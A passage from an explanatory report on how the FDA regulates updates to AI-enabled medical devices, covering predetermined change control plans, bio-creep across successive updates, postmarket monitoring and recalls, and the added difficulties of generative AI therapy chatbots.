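Stakeholders disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to fill that gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, some want new approaches to monitoring AI devices after sale, while others think existing law is flexible enough. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has also told the agency to assess whether it needs more authority to oversee that performance, with a report due within 90 days of the passage of its fiscal 2026 funding.

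Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device, an approach given less weight in the 2019 article.

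## Approving future changes in advance

A maker can ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes at the same time as the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out what it intends to change and how it will test the result. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and confirms that each new version meets the plan's criteria.

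Plans are optional. They cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a maker still handles bug fixes and new logos through its own documentation.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed these plans in its April 2019 discussion paper on AI software. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the agency at the time called the list of expected changes "SaMD pre-specifications" (SaMD stands for software as a medical device). In January 2021 it promised guidance on the subject in an action plan.

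Congress wrote advance approval of changes into law on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, as summarised in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lets the maker of a device with premarket approval or 510(k) clearance make changes consistent with an authorised plan without a further submission. It also lets the FDA require the maker to label the device for safe use as it changes, to notify people if it does not work as intended under the plan, and to meet performance requirements. Officials explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section applies to every type of device, not only to AI.

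Section 515C does not cover De Novo requests, the route EndeavorRx took. For those, the FDA relies on the De Novo law itself and expects to write special controls, which may include requirements for the plan. If Akili had asked in 2020 to retrain its game under a plan, the special controls for ADHD software might have included conditions on updates, which Lumos Labs would also have had to take into account.

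The FDA drafted the guidance in April 2023 and finalised it on 4 December 2024 with few changes. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the most noteworthy change was to the title, which the FDA widened from machine learning to AI in general.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, but its web page for the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), does not list any changes. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported in its newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) that the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order. The substance appears to be the same, since the law firm Knobbe Martens describes the same three-part plan in the reissued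 version.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators could do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### What goes into a plan

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the update, and whether every user will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be far too vague.

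The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, which patients it will represent and how the maker will establish the right answer for each case. The maker must also keep the test data away from the people developing the new version.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work. The trigger could be a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift.
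- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the criteria for acceptance, all fixed in advance. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, which helps to guard against gradual decline.
- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, how it will revise the labelling and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

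In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker compares the original device with versions that each include one change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

Such interactions could matter in a game like EndeavorRx. Suppose a plan allowed new phones that register taps slightly late, and also allowed the game to add less response time after each error. The staircase would normally correct for the late taps by giving the child more time. With smaller increases, the correction would take longer, and the child would spend more of the session failing.

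The FDA reviews all three parts along with the device. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A maker whose device is already on sale can add a plan only through a new submission, and changing an authorised plan generally requires one too. The maker may be able to use the quicker Special 510(k) to change an existing plan, but FDA officials thought it would be difficult to establish a first plan that way.

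If a predicate has a plan, a competitor's new device must normally match the version that the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under the plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Which changes fit

The FDA describes three types of change that may be appropriate to include in a plan for an AI device. The maker can improve measured performance by retraining on new data of the same kind. It can make the device work with new inputs or equipment, such as another brand of scanner or an updated operating system. It can also tailor the device to a subgroup of the patients the label already covers, once it has enough data on that subgroup.

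The guidance includes invented examples that show where the limits lie:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Analysis of skin lesions | More phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
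| Advice on ventilator settings | Better advice for one group of patients at particular sites | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Detection of misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and more models of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the maker still needs a new submission because it could not use the plan's method for deciding which settings were right.

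The new version must keep the same intended use, and the FDA believes it should generally keep the same indications too. The agency thinks most changes to the patients or conditions listed on a label are too difficult to assess in advance. It mentions adding the name of another compatible device as one exception.

EndeavorRx 3.0 had no plan. A plan might have covered the move to Android, since compatibility with new hardware is one of the FDA's three types of change, but it would almost certainly not have covered the wider age range, which was the main reason for the submission.

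### Failed, automatic and local updates

If a new version fails its test, the maker must record the failure and may not release the change. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. This exception is sensible but open to abuse, because a maker that wants to release an update has a strong reason to look for such a cause.

A maker that releases an update that failed its tests is departing from its authorised plan. The FDA says this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that the maker may not sell. The agency can seize such products or ask a court to stop the sales. But it would first have to find out that the update had failed, and the maker keeps the test results in its own records.

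The FDA gives less specific advice about updates that turn out badly after release. It asks whether makers will have "criteria and/or a plan" for returning to an earlier version, but does not always require one. It also expects makers to monitor safety and performance, and asks those without a risk-based monitoring plan to explain why they do not need one.

The FDA says it will also consider plans that cover continuously learning software, though these are more complex. It suggests that makers set firm limits on what an automatic update can change. The rule about failed tests still applies, so the software presumably has to test each new version before patients use it. That makes it more like a program that its maker retrains very often than one that changes with every patient.

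The maker can also plan local updates, which differ between hospitals or even between patients. It has to explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the label has to describe the version each site is using.

Local versions are harder to test because each site has fewer patients. If a hospital has 50 confirmed cases of a disease and the local version detects 45 of them, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 98%. The hospital could not tell whether the new version was as good as an original that detected 93%, or clearly worse. A maker could pool results from many sites, but that would test the process that produces local versions, not each version.

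The overnight game described earlier rewrites its difficulty rule for each child. Its maker could present the rewriting as part of the original device and test it in a single trial. The maker could instead present each new rule as a local update under a plan, but this would be much less practical because every child's rule would need to pass a test every night.

### A plan for retraining an ADHD game

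Consider an invented game that uses the ACE-X staircase. The maker wants to adjust the 40-millisecond rise after an error four times a year, using records from all its players, so that children enjoy the game more and finish more sessions. A short plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted change | The maker may set the rise after an error anywhere from 35 to 45 milliseconds. It may not change the tasks, the patients or the claim |
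| Data | Play records from children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD. The children in the test take no part in the retraining |
| Test | A randomised trial of the new version against the original, with TOVA scores before and after four weeks of play |
| Threshold | The 95% confidence interval must rule out an average TOVA result 0.45 points or more below the original's |
| Failure | The maker records the result and keeps the current version |
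| Release | New patients get the new version, and children already in treatment finish on the version they started with. Families and clinicians receive a summary of the change |
| Rollback | The maker restores the previous version within two days if players' median success rate leaves the range of 76–84% for a week, or if reports of side effects per player double |
| Impact assessment | A lower setting may frustrate children. A higher one may make the game too easy to work |

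The permitted range is narrow. Children would settle at a success rate of about 78% at 35 milliseconds and about 82% at 45 milliseconds. The threshold of 0.45 points is again half of EndeavorRx's advantage in STARS-ADHD.

The FDA might not treat this as an AI plan, since a staircase is not obviously AI, but section 515C also covers other software. At the FDA webinar, someone asked about using AI to retrain an algorithm that had not originally used it. MiRa Jacobs, who leads a digital health policy division at the agency, called this a reasonable use of a plan, depending on the details. Her colleague Nicholas Petrick warned that it could be difficult, because the studies behind the original software might be very different from those an AI version would need.

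The plan fails because the test would take far longer than the time between updates. If the new version is as good as the original, the maker needs about 780 children on each version, or about 1,560 in total, for an 80% chance of passing, by the same formula as in the previous section. STARS-ADHD took roughly 16 months to enrol 348 children. At that pace, enrolment alone would take about six years for one update, and the maker had planned to update the game every three months.

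The threshold is also too generous. The confidence interval for the benefit in STARS-ADHD went down to 0.24 points. If the true benefit is near the bottom of that interval, a loss of 0.45 points would remove all of it. Statisticians often base the permitted loss on the low end of the interval to avoid this problem. Allowing a loss of 0.12 points, half of the low end, would require about 11,000 children on each version.

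The law may allow a plan that depends on trials. Studies of devices that pose a significant risk to participants need the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official on the panel, said a change needing such permission would probably be too significant for a plan. A trial of a slightly retuned game would probably not need it, because the known side effects are mild, but an ethics board would still have to approve the study. The main obstacle is the number of children a trial would need.

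Instead of running the trial, the maker could simulate thousands of players and check that nearly all of them settle at a success rate between 77% and 83%. The simulation would take an afternoon and would catch programming errors, but it would be evidence of benefit only if children improve equally at every success rate in that range.

A better approach is to run one large trial before asking the FDA to approve the plan. The maker could assign children at random to a rise of 35, 40 or 45 milliseconds. With the 0.45-point threshold, the trial would need about 2,350 children. If both extremes worked about as well as the middle setting, it would be reasonable to assume that the settings in between did too, since small changes to a staircase have small effects. Simulations could then be enough for each later update.

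Even then, the plan might not help much. If the range is narrow enough that everyone agrees the changes are harmless, the maker may not need a new submission for them anyway. For a range wide enough that retraining makes a real difference, the maker needs strong evidence that the extremes are safe and effective. A plan would help most with changes large enough to require review but small enough for existing evidence to cover.

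Changes to diagnostic software are much easier to approve in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. When the FDA authorised the original device through De Novo, it also authorised a plan for updates. Under that plan, the updated program had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to compare results in subgroups with those of the previous version, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

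Fibresolve's maker could run both versions on the same stored cases, because a new version does not alter a patient's scan or diagnosis. Treatments can't be compared this way, because a child who has spent four weeks playing one version of a game cannot then play the other from the same starting point. Plans therefore work much better for software that produces an answer someone can check than for software that treats people.

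### How many makers use plans

Few AI-enabled devices have an authorised predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023. The search did not cover devices authorised before 2023, so earlier plans may exist.

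The researchers also checked which parts of each plan were publicly reported:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For about one plan in ten, the public record does not show what the maker is allowed to change. For more than a quarter of plans, the record omits at least one of the four elements, though the confidential plan may include it. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but makers may withhold trade secrets.

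Patients and clinicians may not easily notice an update either. Among plans that described how users would be notified, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a message in the software and 30% direct contact. Just over half used more than one method. A parent who has learned to use a game is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a message on the screen would probably work better.

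*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found higher use. Of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had plans, including 15 in radiology and four in neurology. The two studies probably selected or classified devices differently, because if both counts were right, 2024 would account for 28 of the 43 plans, leaving only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. Both found that the great majority of makers did not use a plan.

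Dabek and colleagues called the low figure a possible missed opportunity and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Inexperience does not seem to be the main barrier, since companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans.

Demand for plans may also be lower than the FDA expected in 2019. Makers generally leave AI devices unchanged after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on US and European rules for medical AI. A company that does not intend to retrain its software gains nothing from a plan, and one that expects a single large update may find it simpler to file a second 510(k). The uptake figures count authorised plans, not the updates released under them, so they cannot show whether plans have led to better devices.

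### Two other answers

The FDA also tried to assess the company instead of each product. In its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, the agency worked from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Pear Therapeutics. The idea was that a company with a proven record of building and monitoring software well could earn a lighter review of its products, or in some cases none. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes the FDA's 2021 action plan as partly an evolution of that approach.

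The statute limited Pre-Cert because it requires the FDA to judge each device, and a good opinion of the company cannot replace that judgment. In its final report on the pilot, in September 2022, the agency concluded that a new approach of this kind would require Congress to change the law. Three months later Congress passed section 515C, which kept the review of individual devices and allowed it to cover plans for future changes.

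Pre-Cert would have suited frequent updates better than plans do, because the maker would not have had to predict each change. But a company can deteriorate after a regulator has assessed it, and Pear failed less than a year after the pilot ended.

The quality of the company matters under a plan too, since the maker runs the tests and decides whether to release the update. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the maker does not comply with manufacturing quality rules. For 510(k) devices, it may withhold clearance only if the failure to comply is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. A small developer of low-risk games could therefore get a plan cleared with little scrutiny of whether it has the staff to carry it out.

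The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the American plans. Under Article 43, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets EU rules, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

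Medical devices must also comply with separate EU device law, which has its own rules about changes. A maker that qualifies for the AI Act's exemption may therefore still need approval for the same update under those rules.

The exemption has not yet had a practical effect on medical devices. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2027 as the date its high-risk rules would start applying to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

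## How updates that each pass can make a product worse

A maker can follow its change control plan exactly and still end up with a worse product. For example, a program might detect a disease with a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it finds 90% of true cases. If the plan accepts any new version whose sensitivity is at most 0.02 lower than the last one's, ten updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity by as much as 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The program would then miss 30 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10.

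Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials in which a company only has to show that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can slip a little each time. The risk is higher with software because makers can release updates much faster than new drugs.

A plan that allowed no loss at all would rule out many good updates. No test can prove that two versions perform identically, and a maker may reasonably give up a little sensitivity for a large gain in specificity, the share of healthy people whom the program correctly clears.

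### Which version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a maker that proposes a new version at regular intervals and an automatic policy that decides whether to release it. To pass, a version may not fall more than 0.05 below the comparison version on either sensitivity or specificity, and it must be better on at least one of them. The policies differ mainly in which version they use for the comparison. The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs in three of the simulations:

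| Policy | Gradual decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Accept everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Match the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Match the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Match every earlier version, with a cap on errors | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
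| The same, with a looser cap after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

In the gradual decline simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating between proposals. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version in use, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures. Under the policy of matching the latest version, the maker released about nine updates, and the product's score fell by roughly 0.07 on each measure. Comparing proposals with the original version prevented nearly all of this loss.

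Comparing proposals only with the original version has a different weakness, which appeared when proposals alternately improved and declined. The original performed poorly, so almost any proposal could match it. Under this policy, the maker released about 42 updates and lost much of its earlier improvement, while the policies that compared each proposal with every earlier version kept sensitivity at about 0.80.

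The FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one would not fully solve this. Suppose updates raise sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.96, and the plan allows a loss of up to 0.02 against either version. Four more updates could then lower it to 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, and all four would pass both comparisons. A maker that wants to protect its gains also has to compare new versions with the best one so far.

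Stricter policies delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the maker released about three updates under the policy with the fixed cap on errors, compared with 18 when it could release everything. Sensitivity reached about 0.80 under both policies, but patients waited longer for it under the fixed cap.

Comparing an update with the original version can block an improvement. Suppose earlier updates have lowered sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.89, and the maker proposes a version that restores it to 0.90. The maker tests it on 500 confirmed cases, with a margin of 0.02 and a 5% error rate. If the sensitivities of the older versions are already known, the new version has about a 65% chance of passing when compared with the version in use, but less than a 40% chance when compared with the original. Testing more cases would improve the odds but cost more.

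### Twenty tests, one lucky pass

Even a well-chosen comparison can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a maker tests an update that makes no difference, and the test has a 5% chance of passing it as an improvement. Over 20 independent tests of such updates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A maker that updates monthly would run 20 tests in under two years. A useless update does little harm by itself, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful updates. If each of 20 updates is barely worse than the plan allows, the chance that at least one passes is also about 64%.

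The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, so each of 20 tests gets 0.25%. The maker then needs slightly more than twice as many patients per test to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size. The maker must also know how many tests it will run. If updates continue indefinitely, each test's share shrinks towards zero and almost no update passes.

Feng and colleagues therefore capped errors within a moving window. Their policy keeps the expected number of bad releases at or below 0.2 in any 15 consecutive intervals, and the maker regains some of its allowance as old tests drop out of the window. The looser version also gives the maker more allowance for proving that an update is better. But neither version guards against bad releases over a product's whole life. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years and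 leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Using the same test data again

These calculations assume new patients for every test. Confirmed cases are expensive to collect, so a maker will be tempted to reuse the ones it has.

Suppose 20 versions of a program all have a true sensitivity of 0.90, and the maker tests them on the same 200 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.02, and if the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 0.94. That version would probably score about 0.90 on new cases, but it will score 0.94 every time it is retested on the original 200, and later versions built from it will keep some of that chance increase on those cases.

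A maker can also fit its program to the test data without training on them. If engineers see which scans a version got wrong, they will naturally try changes that correct those errors. A ban on using the same patient's data for both training and testing, such as the one in the plan for Fibresolve, does not prevent this.

The cleanest remedy is to test each version on cases collected after the developers have finished it. When that is too expensive, testers can reuse the same cases but tell the developers less about the results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) presents methods for doing this with small medical data sets. If the developers learn only whether a version passed, their possible next steps form a tree that branches after each test, and a statistician can set thresholds that account for all the branches. Successive versions also tend to share most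 of their training data and make similar errors, so 20 such tests carry less risk of a false approval than 20 independent ones.

It would help if an outside body held the test data, because under a change control plan the testers and the developers usually work for the same company.

### When the patients change

Another weakness of policies that cap errors over many updates is that their guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the distribution changed, and each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. Their policy with the fixed cap approved some of these versions, and average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.687, compared with 0.712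 if the maker had never updated the software.

A program that is never updated can also drift, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. To notice a decline, someone has to compare the program's answers with the correct ones, which takes more patients than one might expect.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from *p*₀ to *p*₁, using a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

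*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, *n* is about 250. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital must establish the correct diagnosis for about 5,000 patients to find 250 cases. At 100 patients a week, that would take almost a year. Detecting a fall of 0.02, the loss a single update might be allowed, would take about 1,470 cases and more than five years.

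Checking more often brings back the problem of repeated tests. If a hospital runs 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

### Late, missing and altered answers

The calculation also assumes that the hospital learns each patient's true diagnosis. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for early cancer whose result counts as correct if doctors diagnose cancer within 30 months. Anyone who checks the test's sensitivity today can fully judge only predictions made at least 30 months ago, and the maker may since have replaced the version that made them.

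Sometimes nobody finds out whether the program was right. If doctors order further tests only for patients whom the program flags, nobody looks for the cases it missed, which are needed to measure its sensitivity. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes an example from the UK, where hospitals normally audit X-ray reports by looking for discrepancies between readers. They cannot do this if the AI alone reports an X-ray as "normal". The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of these images. This is a sound solution, though it takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

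Treatment can also change the outcome that a program predicts. Suppose a program flags 100 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate, and 80 of them would do so without extra care. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 40 patients deteriorate. The share of correct alerts seems to have dropped from 80% to 40%, although the program works as well as before and is helping people. If the maker retrains it on these records, the new version may learn that such patients are fairly safe and stop flagging them.

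Hospitals could avoid this by withholding some alerts at random, but few would withhold them for patients who might die. They can instead record what staff did after each alert and try to adjust for it, which is more acceptable but less reliable.

### What reports and recalls catch

The FDA collects adverse event reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose meter, accounted for 63% of the reports. (The article also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but this cannot be right, because the four largest product types in its own table add up to only 82%.)

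All 943 reports omitted the location of the event, 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report, and 32% had no date. The database also doesn't record how many people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

More complete reports would still miss most drift. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. A program that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease has not malfunctioned if that patient turns out to be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is clearly too high, but no single patient's report would reveal this. Babic and colleagues propose that makers also report every three months on changes in training data and conditions of use.

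Recalls provide somewhat better evidence, because a maker or the FDA has at least identified a fault. (A recall can mean a correction, not only a withdrawal.) The studies agree that recalls are uncommon:

- Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls of 60 out of 950 devices (6.3%). There were 182 recalls in all, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.
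- Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls of 43 out of 903 devices (4.8%). For those devices, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.
- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, puts the share of recalled devices at 5.8% and the share with reported adverse events at 5.2%.

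These low figures could mean that the devices work well or that nobody notices when they get worse. The timing of recalls at least partly fits the second explanation. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Early recalls suggest faults present from the start. Slow decline should lead to later recalls, although many of these devices are too new for that to have happened yet.

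Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. They found no entry in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and company name, so they may have missed some entries. Even so, reports and notices look like a poor early warning system if about half of the recalled devices never appeared in them.

Recall counts also leave out repairs made through software updates that makers do not label as recalls. Lee and colleagues did not count such updates, which may be common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. This casts some doubt on the claim in *AEGIS* that makers generally leave AI devices unchanged, though a new version can fix a bug or add a feature without retraining the model.

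Hospitals see problems that never become recalls. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 leaders in safety, quality and related fields. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey measured how many people had seen such an output, not how often AI makes errors. ECRI now asks clinicians across the US to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error.

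### Two FDA initiatives and what followed

On 7 January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. It covers what makers should submit before sale, including a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes its advice on declining performance, which is that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes in performance.

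*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-authorised healthcare AI models had such a plan. The draft has probably not changed this much, since it is neither binding nor final. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA put it on a list of documents to finish in fiscal 2026 if resources allowed. It has since become a top priority, but it was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after publication, as Taylor reported.

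ECRI's *AI Resources* lists the nonprofit's response to the FDA's September 2025 request for comments on real-world performance. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments again, on generative AI devices, in a discussion paper whose topics include monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026).

The FDA took more concrete action at the end of 2026, when it hired ECRI to build a national system for monitoring clinical AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from a group of US hospitals and publish the results in reports and online dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first full year of data is unlikely to be ready before 2028.

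Pooling data from many hospitals is a good way to get a large enough sample. Fifty hospitals that each see 100 patients a week could together reach 5,000 patients in a week, while one hospital would take about a year. They would still need a correct diagnosis for each patient, and the average could hide a drop in performance at one hospital.

### Would anyone notice if EndeavorRx stopped working?

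A hospital network would probably not notice if EndeavorRx got worse, because children play it at home. Adverse event reports have provided little evidence either. Lakhan (2025), in *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, searched MAUDE up to April 2025 for reports on 13 prescription software treatments and found two. One was from an EndeavorRx user who said it had not worked and reported no physical harm.

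Lakhan works for a company that makes two of the 13 products, but he warns against taking the low count as proof of safety. The count is even weaker evidence of benefit. If ordinary use resembles STARS-ADHD, about 530 of every 1,000 treated children do not improve by the preset amount on the TOVA. Yet the FDA received only one report of this kind in almost five years.

Akili receives far more data from the game itself, but the adaptive algorithm makes these data hard to interpret. An algorithm that adjusts the difficulty to aim for 80% accuracy brings nearly every child to about 80%, whether or not the child's attention is improving. The difficulty level a child reaches is more informative, but it may rise just because the child has practised the game.

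The FDA accepted a benefit measured on the TOVA, a test that families do not normally take at home. Akili could arrange the test for a sample of new patients before and after treatment, and compare their average gain with the 0.93 points gained in STARS-ADHD. If it treats that figure as a known standard, it would need about 300 children, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of half the game's advantage over the control. But if doctors had begun to prescribe the game to children with milder problems, the average gain could shrink because there was less regression to the mean, and the game would look worse than it was. To rule this out, Akili would need a randomised control group, which is much harder to arrange once doctors can prescribe the game.

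Bio-creep could also happen quickly in a treatment with such a small effect. The invented plan for retraining an ADHD game allowed a loss of up to 0.45 TOVA points compared with the original. If the plan had compared each update with the previous version instead, two permitted updates could have removed the entire 0.90-point advantage.

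## Generative AI and models changed by another company

A patient can write anything to a therapy chatbot, and it can write almost anything back, whereas a child playing EndeavorRx can only tap, steer or stop. The chatbot's maker will often rent the underlying foundation model from another company, which may replace the model on its own schedule. A reviewer of such a chatbot therefore faces all the problems of retrained software, plus several that a game does not have.

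### What a conversation adds

In EndeavorRx, the input *x* is taps and tilts, and the output *y* is mostly a speed or a time limit, so a reviewer can work out the worst that the game could do. With a chatbot, both *x* and *y* are free text. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA wrote in a 2026 discussion paper that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Replies also vary randomly, so a message that got a good reply in testing can still get a bad one later.

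Testing a model's reply to one message also reveals less about its replies to similar messages than testing one of the game's difficulty settings reveals about similar settings, which have nearly the same effect. A patient who writes "I can't do this any more" may be talking about a breathing exercise or about suicide, and the right reply depends on what the patient said earlier.

The purpose of a conversation can also shift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, describes tools that start with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. A parent might ask an ADHD chatbot for a bedtime routine, mention that the child's medication seems to disturb sleep, and be advised to skip the afternoon dose. Intended use depends mainly on what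 the maker claims, and this maker never claimed that its product adjusts medication, so one such conversation probably would not change the intended use. The family would still have received medical advice that no reviewer had considered.

The last difficulty is that the model's parameters, *θ*, may belong to another company. The maker writes the model's instructions and the filters around it, but the supplier decides when to replace the model. A replacement can change every reply at once, even if the maker has not changed its own code.

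### Could a therapy chatbot meet the EndeavorRx controls?

Section 882.5803 covers only ADHD. A chatbot for depression would be closer to section 882.5801, which covers computerised behavioural therapy and has similar controls. But a chatbot that treated ADHD would have to meet the EndeavorRx controls if it were classified under section 882.5803, and those controls are a good test of how far this kind of review can be applied to chatbots.

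A maker can run a clinical trial of a generative AI product. Researchers trained a chatbot called Therabot on sample therapy exchanges they had written, and offered it to people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptoms than people who had not used it, according to the Associated Press' *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast moving and complicated landscape*. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, called the results promising but said larger studies were needed.

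A comparison with people who got no chatbot cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of expecting to improve. STARS-ADHD gave its comparison group a word game to separate the two. A person also monitored every Therabot conversation and stepped in if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. The FDA's control requires testing under the conditions on the label, so the trial is much stronger evidence for a monitored chatbot than for one that patients use alone.

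The same control requires the maker to record all adverse events, but a trial will include few of the situations that matter most. Suppose 500 patients each have 24 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal crisis. The trial would include about 12 crises. If the chatbot handled all 12 well, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in a crisis would still be

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

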